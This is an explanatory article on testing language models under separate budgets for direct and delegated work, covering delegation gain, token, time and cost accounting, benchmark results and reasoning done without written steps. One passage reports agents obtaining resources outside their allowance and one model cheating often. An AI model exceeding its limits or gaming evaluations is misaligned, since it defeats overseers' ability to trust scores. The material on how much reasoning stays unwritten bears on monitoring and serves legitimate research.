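# Unequal budgets for direct and delegated work in testing language models

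## What does it mean for a model to do a task itself?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. When given a problem, it can work out the answer in the text it writes. It can also write something that gets the problem solved elsewhere, such as a program for a computer to run, a plan, or instructions to other copies of the model. Some tests limit these two kinds of work separately. Testers change one limit while keeping the other fixed, then infer from the change in score how much of the work the model did itself and how much it delegated.

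That inference is harder than it looks, and most of the difficulty appears even in the small task of adding up all the prime numbers below 10,000. There are 1,229 of them, and OEIS's *a(n) = sum of primes < 10^n*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists their sum as 5,736,396.

### One sum, three ways

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a word. To add up the primes in text, it writes out its reasoning before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). It checks whether each candidate number is prime and keeps a running total, which is 17 after the first four primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) and 28 after the fifth (11). It then has more than 1,200 additions left to do.

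The task is difficult because it is long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how length affects accuracy, assuming for simplicity that each step has the same probability *p* of being correct and that the model never corrects an error. The probability of completing *n* steps correctly is then *p*ⁿ. A model that adds correctly 99 times in 100 has an even chance of completing about 69 additions without an error. To have an even chance of completing 1,229, it can make only about one error in 1,800 additions.

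Their experiment was similar to the prime sum. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common words, then gave it a list of words and asked for the total. The model didn't have to devise a plan or remember any facts, so the experiment tested only whether it could carry out the steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in one go at an accuracy of 80% or better, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The prime sum involves larger numbers, up to 10,000, and the model also has to find the primes, but the result suggests that doing the whole sum in text was already within reach of the best model of 2025, provided it was allowed to write enough.

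The same model could write this instead:

`sum(n for n in range(2, 10000) if all(n % k for k in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1)))`

An interpreter, a program that runs code and returns the result, computes 5,736,396 from that line in less than a second. The model reaches the interpreter through a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its input. The call has no effect until other software, called the harness or scaffold, reads it, runs the tool and puts the result into the text that the model reads next. The harness also supplies instructions and memory, and it runs the loop of calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM + Harness" as its definition of a model that can act.

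Their example of a tool is a function that takes one whole number and reports whether it is prime. A model with that tool and no interpreter would have to make thousands of calls and still do all the adding in text. We therefore cannot tell much about which part of the task a model delegated just from knowing that it "used a tool".

The third way is to divide the work. A controller is the model call or agent that decides what happens next and who does it, and a worker (or sub-agent) carries out an assignment. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) also counts ordinary algorithms among the controllers that run and combine the steps of a solution. Here the controller might give one worker the primes below 1,000 and another the primes with four digits. The workers should report 76,127 and 5,660,269 (the second figure is in OEIS's *Sum of all primes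 having n decimal digits*), and the controller adds the two. This division is correct but bad, because one worker gets 168 primes and the other 1,061.

### Direct, meta-level and delegated work

Direct work is the part of a task that the model carries out in its own output, such as calculating or choosing a move in a game. Meta-level work is arranging for the task to be done, which includes writing code, planning, assigning and checking. Delegated work is the part done outside the model's own output, such as by an interpreter, a search program or another model call.

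When the model does the prime sum in text, all of the work is direct. When it writes the line of Python, writing the code is meta-level work and the interpreter's arithmetic is delegated. With two workers, splitting the sum between them is meta-level work and the partial sums are delegated, but the controller does the last addition, 76,127 + 5,660,269, directly.

The labels are less clear when the question is whether the model that wrote the program solved the problem. The line of code is right only because it starts at 2, stops short of 10,000, and tries divisors up to the square root. Writing it shows a grasp of what a prime is, but not an ability to add up 1,229 numbers. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *PAL*, which presented an early version of this method, that "solving is delegated to the interpreter". That is a fair description if solving means calculating, but the model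 did the solving if it means working out what to calculate.

A model can explain a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, yet correctly explained how to compare decimals. Zhang concludes that the architecture of language models rules out reliable execution, but the analysis sets aside tools and explicit reasoning aids, and the conclusion is hard to reconcile with a model that gets through two thousand additions in a row. The narrower observation still holds, and it is a good reason to measure explanation and execution separately.

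The distinction between direct and delegated work is less clear in two more cases. If the task is to deliver a program, writing code is direct work, because the code is the task itself rather than a means of getting it done. If the workers are copies of the controller, the same model has done everything, and the partial sums count as delegated only relative to the call that assigned them.

### Two allowances

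A budget is a limit on some resource during a task: tokens, model calls, tool calls, time, money or actions. An asymmetric budget limits direct work by one amount and meta-level or delegated work by another. Write *d* for the direct allowance and *m* for the allowance for meta-level and delegated work together. Then A(*d*, *m*) is the model's accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right under those two limits, and A(*d*, 0) is its accuracy when it must do everything in its own text. The difference is the delegation gain:

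**delegation gain = A(*d*, *m*) − A(*d*, 0)**

Suppose a tester cuts *d* and leaves *m* alone. With a few hundred tokens for direct work, the running total of primes does not fit, and A(*d*, 0) is close to zero unless the model has memorised the answer. The line of code still fits within *m*, so A(*d*, *m*) stays high and the delegation gain is nearly as large as it can be. Now let *d* grow to a hundred thousand tokens. A strong model may get the sum right in text, and the gain then shrinks towards zero, although the model writes the same program. A large delegation gain may therefore reflect either good delegation or just a small *d*. A very small *d* can severely limit direct work. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, even the largest models without built-in reasoning could not reliably add more than about six numbers when they had to answer at once, with no written working.

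Cutting *m* doesn't change A(*d*, 0), which doesn't depend on it. A(*d*, *m*) usually drops towards A(*d*, 0), and it tends to drop in jumps because an unfinished program computes nothing. It can also drop below A(*d*, 0). If a model spends its effort on code it lacks the budget to finish, then answers without having done the sum in text, it does worse than it would have without an interpreter, and the delegation gain is negative.

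Raising the budgets for direct and delegated work together shows the effect of a bigger total budget, but not which kind of work produced the gain. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) set a limit on the money spent per task, which covered all of a model's work. Raising the limit from $1 to $50 lifted Claude Fable 5's score by 43.4 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 12.3. The evidence on delegation does not support the explanation that Claude Fable 5 gained more by using the money to start more sub-agents. Using a harness that let models start sub-agents changed the scores of the two heaviest delegators, one of them Claude Fable 5, by less than a point.

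A tester can also hold the total token budget fixed and change only how it is divided. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) split 10,000 tokens in nine ways among a call that proposed a solution, a step that executed it and a call that reviewed it, on 15 hard coding tasks. The best splits solved 14 of the 15 and the worst solved one. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but that difference is too large to be noise. The best splits used only about 3,000 tokens on average, so the total was hardly the constraint. The worst splits probably failed because the proposing call had too little room to write a working program, which left the reviewing call nothing to repair. The result therefore doesn't show how useful reviewing is in general.

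### A hundred invented tasks

Even with both budgets fixed, the delegation gain is a difference between two averages, and different results on individual tasks can produce the same difference. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks twice, once in text only and once with an interpreter available. It solves 60 in text only and 75 with the interpreter available, including 55 that it solves both ways.

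| | Right with code | Wrong with code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in text** | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| **Wrong in text** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The delegation gain is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or a net 15 tasks. With the interpreter, the model solved 20 tasks that it had failed without help, and failed 5 that it had solved. These two numbers cannot be calculated from the scores alone. Scores of 60 and 75 are compatible with any overlap from 35 to 60 tasks, so the model could have gained between 15 and 40 tasks and lost between 0 and 25. The overlap is also needed to calculate that a system that always chose the better route would solve 80 tasks.

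Developers often have this problem in practice. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), written by two Google engineers, describes people who change a harness, see a composite score move by a few points, and "have no idea why it changed".

The five lost tasks also call for caution, because models vary from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several trials of each task for this reason. Suppose that for 60 of the tasks, the model is right nine times in ten, whether it works in text or with code. If it tried each of them once each way, it would by chance get about five right in text and wrong with code, and about five the other way round. The same five tasks should fail again before anyone concludes that the interpreter did harm.

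### "It failed, so it cannot" and "it succeeded, so it can"

People run these tests to infer from a score what a model is able to do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, ask what it means to claim that a model can do something, and what would count as evidence for that claim. A common starting point is the distinction between performance and competence, which comes from linguistics. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard "under ideal conditions". For example, a student can pass an exam by cheating without having the competence, or have the competence but fail because they panic.

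A model's failure on a task doesn't show that it lacks the ability being tested if something else caused the failure. A token limit can cause one, just as a student may fail to solve a problem in their head but solve it with pen and paper. The form in which the model receives the text can also cause one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that "strawberry" may reach a model as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so a mistake about its letters is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. The task itself may also be broken, which Anthropic's engineers say is the most likely explanation when a strong model fails it on every one of many trials.

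In a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf recount, the conclusion about models' abilities depends on what counts as doing the task themselves. Models had done well at completing analogies between strings of letters. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, scores fell, and they inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had failed at counting, because the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without an interpreter. The two sides disagree about whether the "ideal conditions" under which a model is supposed to show its competence include an interpreter, and the definition doesn't settle that.

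A model's success at a task does not always show that it can do the task itself. The sum of the primes below 10,000 is on a public web page, so a model may produce 5,736,396 from memory without adding anything. A tester can guard against this by asking for the sum of the primes below 9,400 instead. If the model had an interpreter, the interpreter did the arithmetic, and the success belongs to the model and its harness jointly. Whether that pair is the right thing to score is disputed. The tester can remove the interpreter to find out whether the model needed it for this sum at this value of *d*. A failure at *m* = 0 does not show that the model can't do the sum, however, because *d* may have been too small for 1,229 additions.

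## How are the budgets counted, and how large must they be?

Whether *d* was too small for 1,229 additions depends on what the tester counted. The possible units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate, and even a token limit may cover only what the model writes or also what it reads. A comparison between working in text and delegating can therefore favor either one, depending on the unit.

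### One problem in six units

In an invented example, a model can solve a problem in text by reading a 100-token question and writing 30,000 tokens of reasoning. It can also use an interpreter and solve the problem in 20 model calls. In that case, its instructions take up 2,000 tokens, it writes 300 tokens in each call, and the interpreter returns 700 tokens of results after every call but the last. The model rereads the whole history at every call, so its input grows from 2,000 tokens in the first call to 21,000 in the last, and totals 230,000.

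| | In text | With an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| All tokens | 30,100 | 236,000 |
| Model calls | 1 | 20 |
| Tool calls | 0 | 19 |
| Time | 10 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Cost, all input at full price | 3.6 cents | 7.6 cents |
| Cost, repeated input at a discount | 3.6 cents | 1.5 cents |

The times assume that the model writes 50 tokens a second and that each program runs for 30 seconds. The prices are those that *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $1.20 per million output tokens, $0.30 per million input tokens, and $0.006 per million input tokens cached from an earlier call.

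Only the interpreter route finishes under a cap of 20,000 output tokens, while only the text route finishes under a cap of 100,000 tokens of all kinds. Which route costs less in dollars depends on whether the provider discounts repeated input. If each program ran for one second, the interpreter route would take a little over two minutes, much less than the text route.

Real agents reread even more than this one. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, in the Claude Code harness on five sets of tasks. For every token they wrote, the models read an average of 54 to 560 tokens, depending on the model and the tasks, but only 1.5 to 7.3 of those were new since the previous call. A cap on all tokens therefore mostly limits rereading, and it most restricts agents that work in many small steps. Output tokens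 are a better measure of how much a model worked, although they don't count anything the interpreter does.

Calls are a cruder unit, because a single model call can produce ten tokens or a hundred thousand. This variation matters most when a test counts the calls of controllers and workers. Tool calls range from listing the files in a folder to starting a sub-agent, and on a set of general research tasks, Qwen's calls to sub-agents took 15 minutes on average.

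A time limit can restrict either how much the model writes or how long its tools run. In the runs that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model's writing took 71% to 98% of the time, so a shorter limit would mostly have cut the writing. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running the tools took 54% to 73% of the time, and the limit mostly restricted how much code an agent could run.

Testers also divide the budget by the number of correct answers, which can reverse a ranking. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, compared five ways of running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent. On school mathematics problems, the most accurate way was to run the agent three times and have another call merge the results. It got 87.7% right and used 15,909 tokens per correct answer. A single run got only 75.7% right, the worst of the five, but used the fewest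 tokens per correct answer, 4,914. This measure favours a method that uses few tokens on the hard problems it fails. Most people would probably prefer a single run followed by one revision, which got 85.9% right at 5,531 tokens per correct answer.

### What agents spend their tokens on

A count of output tokens still mixes direct work with meta-level work. Yuan and colleagues divided the output into thinking, messages and tool calls, and ran each model with thinking on and with it off. With thinking on, thinking tokens made up 46% to 68% of Gemma's output and 29% to 41% of Qwen's. Tool calls still made up more than half of Qwen's output on four of the five sets of tasks. With thinking off, tool calls made up 88% to 98% of Gemma's output and 70% to 82% of Qwen's.

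A tester can't set *d* by capping the thinking and *m* by capping the tool calls, because the categories don't match. Thinking can contain a calculation or a plan for a program, and a tool call can contain the program that the task asks for.

The two allowances also affect each other. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma took 18 turns on average with thinking on and 109 with it off, and one run went on for 786 turns. The main cause was a loop of failed edits. Without thinking, the model tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed 95% of the time. If that test had capped tool calls, the model would have seemed to need a larger tool budget, although the real problem was the lack of thinking.

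### SELF-POT: charging for every call

Yang and colleagues published a benchmark called SELF-POT in October 2026 to measure how much a model gains from extra computation when every call counts against the budget. They estimate

**A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)**

This is the expected success rate of a model *M* that follows a protocol π on tasks *D*, where *I* is the information it can see, *E* the environment, *H* the harness and *B* the budget. The function A(*d*, *m*) left most of these out, but they can affect the score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of 100 programming tasks, and six of its seven failures occurred because the grading environment lacked a common mathematics library. The same programs scored 99 once the testers installed the library, which changed only *E*.

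The rule for the budget is

**output tokens of all calls ≤ k × B**

where *B* is the allowance for one attempt and *k* is 1, 2 or 4. *B* is 131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming task and 393,216 for an agent task, and it includes reasoning. Limits on model calls, tool calls and time also grow with *k*. The same model solves, criticises and selects, and every call adds to the token count and the dollar cost. Few earlier comparisons charged for selection, which can cost as much as another answer. In a trial before the main test, one critique used 58,173 tokens to produce 255 characters of advice.

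The single attempt that Yang and colleagues call "Direct" includes more than direct work. On a programming task, the model may run its program on public examples before submitting it. On an agent task, the attempt is a whole run with tools. SELF-POT therefore compares one attempt with more elaborate uses of the same model and tools, and *k* = 1 does not correspond to *m* = 0.

With twice the budget, the model writes two answers, and a fixed rule picks one without using any tokens. With four times the budget, the model writes three answers and uses the remaining quarter of the budget for joint selection, reading all three and naming the best. In another protocol with four times the budget, the model criticises its answer and then revises it.

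The test set has 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 on the command line. Before running any of the protocols on it, the testers sealed the set on September 21, 2026, by recording digital fingerprints of the files, so nobody could later choose the tasks where extra budget happened to help. They tested five low-cost models and used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as a reference, with one answer per task.

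### From a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 3.6

The five models made 500 attempts at the programming tasks in total. With a single attempt each, they solved 419. Doubling the budget raised the number solved to 450, but quadrupling it with joint selection lowered the number to 376, which is 8.6 percentage points below the single-attempt result.

The models had not become worse at programming. The success rate is coverage, the chance that a run produces at least one correct program, multiplied by selection, the chance that it then submits a correct one. At least one candidate program was correct in 457 of the 500 runs, so coverage was 91%. A correct program was submitted in 376 of those 457 runs, so selection was 82%.

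In 64 of the 81 cases that the models lost at this stage, the selection produced no valid choice, so the harness submitted nothing even though it had a correct program. Yang and colleagues replayed the saved runs with a rule that submits the first non-empty program when the selection fails to produce a usable answer. This recovered 61 tasks and brought the total to 437, which is 3.6 points above the single attempt, and used no new tokens.

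They added this rule after seeing the failures, so the gain helps diagnose what went wrong but is not a fresh test of the rule. The diagnosis is fair because the rule never uses the hidden tests. But the gain gives little reason to use a judge. Keeping the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of a possible 457, and cost 12% to 49% less. On the mathematics tasks, judging with the same fallback beat a majority vote by 186 to 182 on the same 292 sets of answers, a difference too small to show which is better.

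The agent tasks needed a different protocol, because an agent that has sent a message or deleted a file can't always go back and try again. The model drafted two or four plans and carried out only the one it chose. On the workflows, this lowered the average score by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four.

Many runs ended before the model compared any plans, so these scores are not good evidence that comparing plans doesn't help. With two plans, GPT-OSS-120B failed at a planning or selection stage in 117 of 160 workflows, and MiniMax M2.5 failed in 159. Often the model produced no final plan, or wrote a tool call where the harness expected a plan or a choice, and the run ended before the model had taken any action. The scores measure whether the model completed the protocol in the required format. They don't measure the quality of plans that were never carried out.

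DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled the protocol better, so its results are more informative. It went from 78 workflows to 82 with two plans, gaining 34 and losing 30, which is no clear effect. When it had to review its own progress after every two steps, it fell from 78 to 55, gaining 11 and losing 34. That drop is probably real and suggests that frequent self-review hurt this model's performance.

### Budgets that agents don't spend

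A run's nominal budget is its cap, and its realised budget is what it uses. When MiniMax drafted two plans, its cap was twice the usual one, but each workflow cost about a tenth of a cent, against 9.4 cents for a single attempt. The two budgets can differ widely even when nothing goes wrong. Joint selection and revision were compared "at the same budget" only in the sense that both had a cap four times that of a single attempt. On programming tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, joint selection cost 5.8 times as much as a single attempt, and revision cost 1.3 times as much.

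Agents with large budgets often stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any point, but still left most of their budgets unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. In another run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never revised its approach after that, although 110 hours remained. When GPT-5.5 was run on another benchmark, PostTrainBench, it was told to continue each time it stopped. This is a sensible fix, but it changes the protocol, and a model that stopped early without such a reminder would look worse at the same nominal budget.

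Realised cost in dollars also depends on the price list. With joint selection, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of SELF-POT's 60 mathematics tasks at 17.6 cents each, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in single attempts at 10.3 cents each. At those prices, Flash solved fewer tasks and cost more. But DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which lowers Flash's cost to 8.8 cents for the same tokens and answers and makes it cheaper than Opus.

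Paid tools cause a similar problem, because a search service looks free if the tester counts only the model's tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) adds the price of such calls to the budget in its test of defensive security work. It also applies lower budget caps to runs that have already finished. Comparing each run with itself removes a lot of noise, but it assumes that an agent with less money would have started in the same way.

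Testers also need to check that their limits held, because agents have sometimes obtained resources outside their allowance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

### When does a failure at a cap show inability?

Almost any model scores badly if its token cap is small enough. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested large models with small token caps on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10%. Qwen-80B and Kimi scored zero and used exactly 2,048 tokens on average, which suggests that every run hit a limit at that length. A far smaller model that Zeng and colleagues had trained to reason briefly scored 30% with an average of 1,945 tokens, although its cap was 8,192. Its higher score doesn't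 show that it was better at mathematics, because at that length the test measured how briefly a model could reason.

The most extensive evidence on larger caps comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They capped each run at between 5 and 30 million tokens, counting both input and output, and summarised the earlier part of a run when its history grew too long. They then measured how much scores rose when the budget exceeded what published tests typically use.

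| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

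The small gains in software partly reflect where the comparison starts. Published tests limit Terminal-Bench by time and SWE-Bench Pro by turns, and the table starts from the highest of those limits, converted into tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A tester would have seriously underestimated these models at software work with a budget of 1 million tokens, but not with 16 million.

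On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, success kept rising for all ten models up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8% of the tasks fell only when the budget grew from 10 to 50 million. The gains were roughly logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the budget added about the same number of points:

**A(B) ≈ a + b log₂ B**

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A run at AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, but a test needs many tasks and several runs of each. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern on four other benchmarks between 100,000 and 100 million tokens.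 Every system kept improving, but eventually no faster than logarithmically, and past some point starting a new run added more than extending an old one.

McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. Their curves therefore measure coverage and largely leave out selection, the step that often went wrong in SELF-POT. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 17 points to the score of the first answer. Someone who needs one answer and can't check it would not get all of that gain.

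A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either. All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget among ten separate runs and counted the best one, the share of conversations above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%.

How a run ended is better evidence. On FrontierMath, when the models got no feedback, 94% of runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and 6% ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 34% ran out of tokens. A failure at the cap is stronger evidence about the model when the model had stopped making progress before running out of tokens, and when larger caps and fresh starts had stopped helping. Even then, the evidence covers only the harness and tools used in the test.

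### Newer models, and a cap that is deliberately too low

Newer models gain most from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks on every benchmark they compared, and on most benchmarks succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. Their token savings were less consistent. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss part of the progress between model generations.

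Small budgets also cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget therefore affects a model's time horizon, a popular measure of how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete with a given chance of success. For the best models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 when it raised the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. The trend in the horizon across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

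AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million cap for its comparisons over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, the models fail too few tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. The cap makes the tasks harder and keeps the conditions the same for old and new models. This is reasonable for comparing models, as long as nobody reads the result as the most a model can do. But the cap may not work for much longer, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even with the cap in place.

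### More hours

Time limits can change whether humans or AI agents score higher. In METR's RE-Bench (2024), human experts and AI agents worked on the same research-engineering tasks. The best agents outscored the experts when each had two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours because they made better use of the extra time. METR later included RE-Bench in the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, as its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes.

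Since then, agents have become much better at using extra hours, and the ranking of models can now depend on how much time they get. *Bench the Weights* (2026) asks agents to repair damaged neural networks and measures how much of the lost performance they recover. With 25 minutes, a model named Sol recovered 50% on average and one named Neon 25%. With two hours, Sol recovered 65% and Neon 83%. There were only nine problems and 18 runs for each model, but chance is unlikely to explain Neon's jump from 25% to 83%.

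A larger budget can also change which tasks a model does best on. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write data for training other models, raising the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours lifted Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541 and changed the group of tasks on which it scored highest. A statement such as "this model is weak at command-line tasks" may therefore hold only at the time limit tested.

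In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench had run out of time. When they gave a smaller group of agents up to 32 times the original limit, a 20-point difference between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 mostly disappeared, so most of it had been a difference in speed. For most models, few runs still timed out, and the remaining failures are much better evidence of tasks the agents couldn't do. Running every test at 32 times the limit would be expensive, so Buchanan and colleagues instead suggest a minimum limit of 1.5 times what a known correct solution needs to run. This rules out tasks that are impossible to finish in time, but an agent will need far longer to find a solution than to run one.

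Extra time benefits models differently. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, varied the time limit for six models. For its two GPT models, each doubling of the limit added about 5 points, which is again a logarithmic pattern. For its two Claude models, a doubling added about 2 points at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest, so a forecast from their short runs would have been much too low. The Claude models also tended to stop on their own. Under a four-hour limit, Claude Opus often gave up on an aircraft design after about an hour. Other agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. On the aircraft and building designs, splitting the time into several shorter attempts and keeping the best scored 7 to 8 points lower than one long run.

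## How much can a model do without writing out its reasoning?

The smallest useful direct budget leaves room only for the answer. The model has no tools and must begin its reply with the answer, so *m* is zero and *d* is a few tokens. Under that rule, Sinha and colleagues' models could reliably add only about six numbers, but some models can now answer questions that take a person several minutes.

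### One pass through the network

A language model produces each token with one forward pass. The text so far enters the network as lists of numbers, one per token, and passes through a fixed stack of layers (Qwen3-235B has 94). In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it and transforms it. The top layer gives probabilities for the next token. The network processes all the positions in parallel, so one pass contains a lot of computation. But when each calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many the model can do in a single pass.

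Within a pass, information moves up the layers and forward along the text, but never back down. It can get from the top layer to the bottom only through a written token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate how long the chain can get between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is

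**11,322 + 20 log₂ T**

elementary steps, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, that comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps, whereas writing one more token adds a whole new pass. With a hundred tokens of working, the chain can be about a hundred times as long. The bound describes what the architecture permits, and a trained network may use much less of it.

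Some long tasks can be done in a few sequential steps. A network could in principle add the 1,229 primes below 10,000 in pairs, then keep adding the totals in pairs, and finish in 11 rounds. The limit of six numbers therefore probably reflects what those models had learned rather than how many layers they had.

Questions that chain facts together are harder to answer without written reasoning. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, a model needs the age first. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two invented facts in training could not combine them without writing out their reasoning, although they could combine one invented fact with one they already knew. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested chains of natural facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT)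 reasoning* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions with two links and 34% of those with three, and every model was at or near chance with four. Models did better when they only had to add up the same number of facts, which they can recall in parallel. This fits the limited-depth explanation, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

### Putting the limit in human minutes

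Greenblatt had already tried to express this ability as a time horizon in December 2025. The test used 907 mostly easy competition problems, which Greenblatt describes in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Better-known collections were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of their problems correctly and did no worse on the harder ones, which suggests that it had memorised many answers. On the new set, the model solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes when each problem was repeated five times in the prompt.

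The ratings came from Opus 4.5 itself, which Greenblatt asked how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for AIME. If its estimates were all double the true times, the horizon would be doubled too, but its growth rate across models would stay the same. It would be worse if the ratings partly reflected what is hard for a language model, because success would then fall more neatly as "human time" rose than it should. Greenblatt also doubted the ratings below half a minute.

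A larger study, *Think Fast*, followed in June 2026, with Greenblatt among its authors. Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how they and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and output format restrictions kept the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

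The team had records of how long people took on some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the remaining times after seeing examples of human times. The times assume a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, none of which the models had, so the comparison gives people and models unequal budgets.

The team then fitted a curve to each model's results. A logistic curve in the logarithm of human time can be written as

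**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

where *t* is the human time for a question, β is how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose that *h* is three minutes and β is 1. The model then gets 80% of 45-second questions right and 20% of 12-minute ones. A three-minute horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything shorter and nothing longer.

GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes. Across the models, this horizon doubled every 373 days, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. The horizon for software tasks with written reasoning has doubled about every 182 days, and Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4. They conclude that most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text. When they kept only the questions with measured human times, the 373-day doubling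 time stayed roughly the same. This supports the trend, but the three-minute estimate would still shift if the estimated human times were all too long or too short.

They also measured difficulty without human times. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted every question eight times with reasoning, and they took the number of tokens in its shortest successful attempt as the question's length. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved. On this scale, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 reasoning tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571). The interval is narrower partly because the calculation ignores uncertainty in the token counts. GPT-5.5 may reach an answer by a different and shorter route, or remember it, so the result does not mean that it silently performs the steps that o3-mini writes in 1,500 tokens.

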